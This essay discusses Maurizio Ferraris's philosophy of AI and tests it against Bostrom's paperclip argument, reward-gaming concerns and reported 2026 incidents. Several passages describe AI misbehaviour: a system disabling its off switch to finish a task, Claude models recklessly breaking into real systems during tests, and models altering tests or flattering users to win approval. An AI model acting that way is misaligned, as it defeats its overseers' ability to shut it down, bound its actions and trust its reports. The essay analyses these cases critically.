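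In *Pensare con la pelle*, an essay in a design publication, Dario Russo (2025) also follows Ferraris in treating AI as a system of iteration and storage that has no purpose or autonomy. But he is more interested in what people do with technology than in whether it will dominate them. He sees the real challenge as the ecological and human consequences of accumulating so much technology, and says designers should mediate between human needs and technical systems. His position is closer to Ilievska's worry about growth than to Ferraris's optimism.

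Fedriga opens his review with Hero of Alexandria, the ancient engineer who designed temple doors that would open by themselves when someone lit the sacred fire. In a postscript, he adds that Hero apparently never put his machines to work and that slaves opened the doors, which he calls a story about webfare.

### From the abacus to the table leg

Ferraris wrote in 2019 that even an abacus thinks, and added only that humans think about rather more varied things. He still held a similar view in *Doc-Humanity*, where he argued that people knew machines could outdo the mind long before Alan Turing, because whoever first carved a bone to keep track of the moon already knew that memory is unreliable. He also reported Euler's remark that all his mathematics was in his pencil.

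By 2024 Ferraris sounded quite different. He said that calling a machine intelligent is at best a metaphor, and described it as a catachresis, a word borrowed for something that has no name of its own, like the "leg" of a table or the "neck" of a bottle. He compared thinking that artificial intelligence is essentially the same as natural intelligence to thinking that a table leg is more or less the same as a person's leg, and fearing that AI will seize power to worrying that the table leg will start walking.

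Ferraris explained the change in 2024 by arguing that "intelligent" is a word for judging people by human standards. We may call an animal clever for opening a box, but we wouldn't praise a human adult for it, and we can call someone a genius even if he can't tie his shoes. On this view, intelligence belongs to a whole way of living, which a phone does not have. Ferraris still granted that artificial intelligence could become infinitely more skilled than natural intelligence.

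The two positions on machines are compatible, since both hold that a machine can calculate but has no wants. In 2019 "thinking" meant handling signs, which an abacus helps people do and a computer does by itself, while in 2024 "intelligence" meant the life in which a person handles signs for some reason.

Ferraris uses the word "intelligence" in two incompatible ways. In 2019 he distinguished it from reason, which sets ends. In 2024 he included in intelligence much of what he had called reason, and then concluded that machines lacked it. The earlier usage was better because it let him say exactly what he thought machines could and could not do, whereas the later one makes it true almost by definition that no machine is intelligent.

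Ferraris's example of the table leg fits the vocabulary of 2019 more closely. A table leg holds something up, as a human leg does, but it can't walk. In that vocabulary, holding up corresponds to intelligence and walking to having ends. The comparison illustrates Ferraris's view but doesn't support it, because people borrowed the word "leg" for a resemblance, while whether a table can walk depends on how somebody builds it.

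## What he concludes about takeover, machine ethics and responsibility, and how events to 2026 bear on it

Ferraris argues that if machines want nothing, it makes no sense to fear that they will seize power, to try to make them moral, or to hold them responsible for what happens. His argument is much stronger on responsibility than on the fear of takeover.

### The intentionalist fallacy

In 2019 Ferraris wrote that people commit the intentionalist fallacy in political debates about machines taking power as well as in science fiction. He says nobody will ever see an automaton sell itself for a piece of bread or rave in withdrawal from a drug, and that this calm only looks like a virtue.

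The same article describes a wider human habit of seeing intentions where there are none. Ferraris's examples are conspiracy theories, whose believers imagine a single malevolent will behind events. He finds this as superstitious as attributing lightning to Jupiter's anger.

By 2024 Ferraris was calling it implausible that AI would take over "propelled by a blind will to power". He compared AI to an automatic lawnmower, which is complicated but not something anyone expects to seize control. Fedriga draws a similar lesson from *La pelle*, that it makes sense to fear people forgetting they are human, but not machines becoming human.

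Ferraris's argument works well against the fear that AI will rebel because it resents its servitude. Skill at calculation doesn't produce resentment, so anyone with this fear has to explain where the resentment would come from. But things without desires can still be dangerous. Lightning kills people, who still need protection from it, and automatic lawnmowers injure hedgehogs. A machine's lack of hostile desires removes one reason to fear it, but any other reasons depend on what it can do and what someone has set it to do.

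### Danger without desire

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for such a danger in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his example, a company gives a very capable system the harmless goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If someone switches the system off, there will be fewer paperclips, so staying on serves its goal even if it doesn't care about its own existence. Getting more metal, money and computing power also serves the goal, and so does preventing anyone from changing it. Bostrom calls these aims instrumental, because they serve something else, and convergent, because very different goals lead to the same ones.

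A system could disable its off switch without fearing death. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finishing a task if it stays on, but there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its overall chance of finishing is then 72%. Suppose also that disabling the switch would take a little time and so leave it with an 89% chance. If it ranks plans only by their chance of success, it will disable the switch.

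For the example to work, Bostrom has to assume that the system has information about the switch, can disable it and has no goal except the task. A system that gives enough weight to obeying a shutdown order will leave the switch alone. Even a system that protects itself might do better by cooperating with people than by fighting them, so a takeover doesn't follow from self-preservation without further assumptions. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to expect trouble from capable systems with badly chosen goals, but it doesn't prove that every capable system will cause trouble.

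Ferraris cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his 2024 article, but only in a footnote to a remark that AI is not an unparalleled "singularity", and he doesn't answer its argument about means. He told his anonymous reviewer that an internal purpose in a machine would only be a simulation. That reply doesn't help him, because Bostrom's argument only requires a purpose that somebody assigned to the machine.

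The omission matters because Ferraris has no grounds for denying that a machine could work out dangerous means to an end it has been given. He insists that people give machines their purposes, but in his 2019 vocabulary, working out the means to a given end is a task for intelligence, which he says machines have.

### Assigned ends, unexpected means

Events in 2026 provided a modest test of Ferraris's view. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings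 were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

In these cases the testers set the end, which was a hacking exercise. The models chose the means, and nobody had intended those to include real systems. This fits Ferraris's picture of machines rather well, since neither hunger nor a will to power is needed to explain what the models did. But it weakens his step from "no ends of its own" to "no reason for fear", because the harm came from how the models pursued somebody else's end.

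Ferraris could fairly point out that people caused the misconfiguration and told the models something false. That matters for blame, but people will always make such mistakes, and how much damage follows depends on the machine. The makers of a robot lawnmower fix its means as well as its end, so if its owner lays the boundary wire badly, it may ruin the neighbour's tulips, but it won't work out how to get into a closed shed.

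The incidents are weaker evidence for Bostrom's larger claim. Anthropic found that the models had been reckless in carrying out an assigned task, not that they had tried to avoid shutdown or build up resources, and the exercises themselves called for break-ins. The incidents show that a capable system can pursue an assigned end by means its users would have forbidden, but not whether it would ever try to take control.

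### What training rewards

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is much more worried. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Forbes Australia*'s report *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

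A developer might train a model to repair software by rewarding it whenever the program passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by repairing the program, or by altering the tests so that the broken program passes. Training strengthens whatever behavior led to the reward. If the graders often miss the cheating, the developer ends up with a system that is good at passing tests and avoiding detection. A far more capable system of this kind might best secure high scores by controlling the people and computers that do the grading.

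Ferraris himself has noticed a mild case of this. In a chapter on AI in schools, he warns teachers that AI's training makes it agree with us no matter what. If it praises a text's great conceptual density but can't say what the text is about, he says, either it hasn't understood the text or there is nothing to understand. The training is enough to explain the flattery, without supposing that the machine wants to please anyone.

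Such a habit fits awkwardly into his division between internal and external purposes. If the developer and the user both want honest help but the system works towards approval, neither of them assigned that aim, and it didn't come from metabolism either. He could call it a defect rather than a purpose, like a bent sight that makes a rifle shoot left. This describes flattery well, but it is less convincing for a system that plans how to get a high score and finds another route when someone blocks the first.

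Christiano's three-year estimate is a personal judgement, and the mechanism he describes doesn't establish any particular date. Someone who finds him too pessimistic can argue that developers will find better ways to grade models or catch the cheating, but the fact that machines have no metabolism doesn't answer his argument.

### Daggers, table knives and beavers

In his 2024 article, Ferraris also argues against trying to make machines moral. He thinks moralizing ChatGPT makes no more sense than moralizing the daggers that killed Caesar. Designers can build ethical principles into an instrument, as they do when they round the tip of a table knife, but this doesn't make the knife a moral agent. A moral agent must be an organism, but being an organism isn't enough, since it would be absurd to speak of "beaver ethics". Human beings qualify because they combine a living body with tools and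 institutions. Ferraris adds that the same combination makes them capable of evil, and that only human beings can follow Kant's moral law or commit genocide.

Ferraris is scathing about philosophers who respond to every new technology by calling for more ethics, comparing them to military chaplains parachuted into the world of engineers and to Daniele da Volterra, who painted over the nudes in Michelangelo's *Last Judgment*. Twenty years ago they worried about privacy, then about companies exploiting users as free labour, and now about robots seizing power. He concludes that giving ethics primacy over technology is "not only useless but harmful", because it takes time and effort away from practical projects for social justice. He presumably has projects like Webfare in mind.

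Ferraris's table knife example supports the case for AI ethics more than he seems to notice. Much of what people call AI ethics is like rounding the knife's tip. Stopping a model from helping someone make a poison, for instance, doesn't require anyone to believe that the model has a conscience. This work is also harder with AI, because a cutler can see that a knife is blunt, whereas developers have to find out how a language model behaves after they train it. Ferraris says that the ethics of cars now takes the form of the rules of the road. Somebody had to work those rules out, and he doesn't show that the equivalent work on AI has been more trouble than it is worth.

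Ferraris had not softened his position by the end of 2025. One of his latest statements on AI is his chapter on schools in *La scuola che cambia*, a book for Italian teachers by Cresta, Spicci and colleagues. Its print files date from 18 December 2025. In the chapter he repeats Umberto Eco's principle that a computer is a stupid machine for helping intelligent people, not an intelligent machine for helping stupid ones. He asks a chatbot how schools should use AI, gets platitudes, and complains that it is obsessed with ethics. He writes that it seems to assume people will follow rules once they have them, whereas experience shows that there are plenty of rules and the problem is getting anyone to observe them.

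That shrewd remark also applies to machines. AI safety researchers struggle to get a system to follow rules when nobody is checking, or when breaking them brings a higher score. They rarely complain of having too few rules. Ferraris wrote the chapter before the incidents of 2026. He continued to present his view in public that year, and the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart's *What it means to think in the age of AI* (2026) lists him as keynote speaker at an event on *La pelle* in Milan on 26 February.

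### Ten euros in the other pocket

Ferraris has argued since 2019 that responsibility requires at least two organisms that deal with each other socially. In his view, anyone who claims that a computer is responsible, and can therefore vouch for something, is making a conceptual error. He compares it to moving ten euros from your right trouser pocket to your left and thinking you have lent yourself money.

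The comparison draws on his theory of documents, since a debt needs at least two parties. A company that blames its own computer keeps the blame, because the computer is not a second party. Air Canada tried something close to this in a case decided by a Canadian tribunal in 2024. Its website chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

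With the right documents, however, a woman who owns the whole of a small company can lend it ten euros from her purse, and the company will then owe her the money as a separate party, although it has no metabolism. Given his own theory of documents, Ferraris should accept that records can create a debtor. A parliament could presumably make an AI system liable for damages in the same way and require its owners to give it a fund to pay them from. This would settle who pays, but it wouldn't give the system any reason to mind losing the money, and people would still have to answer for having built and used it. Ferraris is therefore right about blame, but not about every form of legal responsibility.

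His view also gives little help in deciding which people are to blame. Blame for the break-ins of 2026 is fairly easy to assign, since Anthropic built the models and made them available for the tests. The question is harder when one company trains a model, another builds a product with it, and a customer gives it a task that leads to something none of them foresaw. In 2024 Ferraris raised the same problem about self-driving cars, asking whether the user, the machine or the programmer is responsible, and complained that such questions only multiply. His argument rules out the machine, but courts and legislators still have to decide which people are responsible.

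### The prediction about invention

In 2019, Ferraris predicted that nobody would ever automate invention. The prediction depends on his definition of invention as a departure from the program that can occur when a living organism interacts with a technical apparatus. Someone may conceive a new device, such as the mobile phone, or find a new use for an old one. Gunpowder was used for fireworks before it was used for war, and people came to use the phone, which was designed for talking, to write and record. In each case, he says, the invention began with an organism's needs.

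On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, as *Understanding AI* reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). A computer has checked every step. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said Claude "far outpaced" him near the end (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

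Finding a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years takes invention by any ordinary standard, and Claude did much of the work. Ferraris can still deny, under his definition, that Claude invented anything. Mathematicians wanted the proof and Claude had no need of it, so on his account the invention began with them.

But if that reply is good enough, nothing could have refuted the prediction. Even if machines produced every new theorem, drug and engine from now on, invention would still count as human as long as some living person wanted the results. Readers in 2019 would naturally have taken Ferraris to be predicting what machines could not do, and that prediction has failed. He can still claim that a machine doesn't care whether it invents anything, but that was already part of his argument from metabolism.

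In his chapter for Cresta and colleagues, Ferraris says that AI has never given him any ideas. He also describes loading all his books of the last five years into one file and questioning it with AI, which produced unexpected connections, unpleasant inconsistencies and some answers that had never occurred to him. He concludes that a text can surprise even its author. But an answer that had never occurred to him sounds very much like an idea, which seems to conflict with his claim that AI has given him none.

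### Floridi's agents without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher who directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale, also thinks that people misdescribe AI. Fontevecchia (2026), who interviewed him for the Argentine newspaper *Perfil*, sums up his view as being that AI is agency rather than intelligence, because it acts and produces effects without understanding anything. The Spanish edition of one of his books is titled *Esto no es inteligencia* (2026), "This Is Not Intelligence". In 2019, Ferraris said nearly the opposite, that machines have intelligence but no ends of their own.

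Part of this disagreement is about words. Floridi holds that machines lack intelligence because they lack understanding, while Ferraris in 2019 dismissed understanding of that kind as a myth. By 2024, when he called machine intelligence a metaphor, Ferraris had moved closer to Floridi. They still differ over whether a machine acts or is only a tool people use, which affects their views on ethics. In 2004 Floridi and his colleague Jeff Sanders argued that a search-and-rescue dog can be the source of a morally good action without having any idea of morality, and that a computer program can be a moral agent in the same limited sense. People could hold such an agent accountable by correcting it or shutting it down, but it would not be responsible, and blaming it would make no sense. Ferraris would no doubt compare this to ascribing ethics to beavers.

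Floridi's vocabulary is better suited to the break-ins of 2026, because the machines chose their own routes to their targets, which a dagger can't do. For the Riemann proof, the vocabulary Ferraris used in 2019 works better. We can define intelligence so that finding the proof didn't require any, but knowing whether a machine is intelligent would then help us very little in predicting what it will be able to do next.

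Floridi is no more worried about a takeover than Ferraris is. In *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), an interview that the Brazilian institute IHU published on 3 December, he dismisses the theory of an AI apocalypse as a sum of misinformation, propaganda, vested interests and greed. That may be true of some people who spread the theory, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, whose argument requires a machine that can plan and act to achieve a goal somebody gave it. Ferraris granted in 2019 that machines can work out plans, and Floridi grants that they can act.
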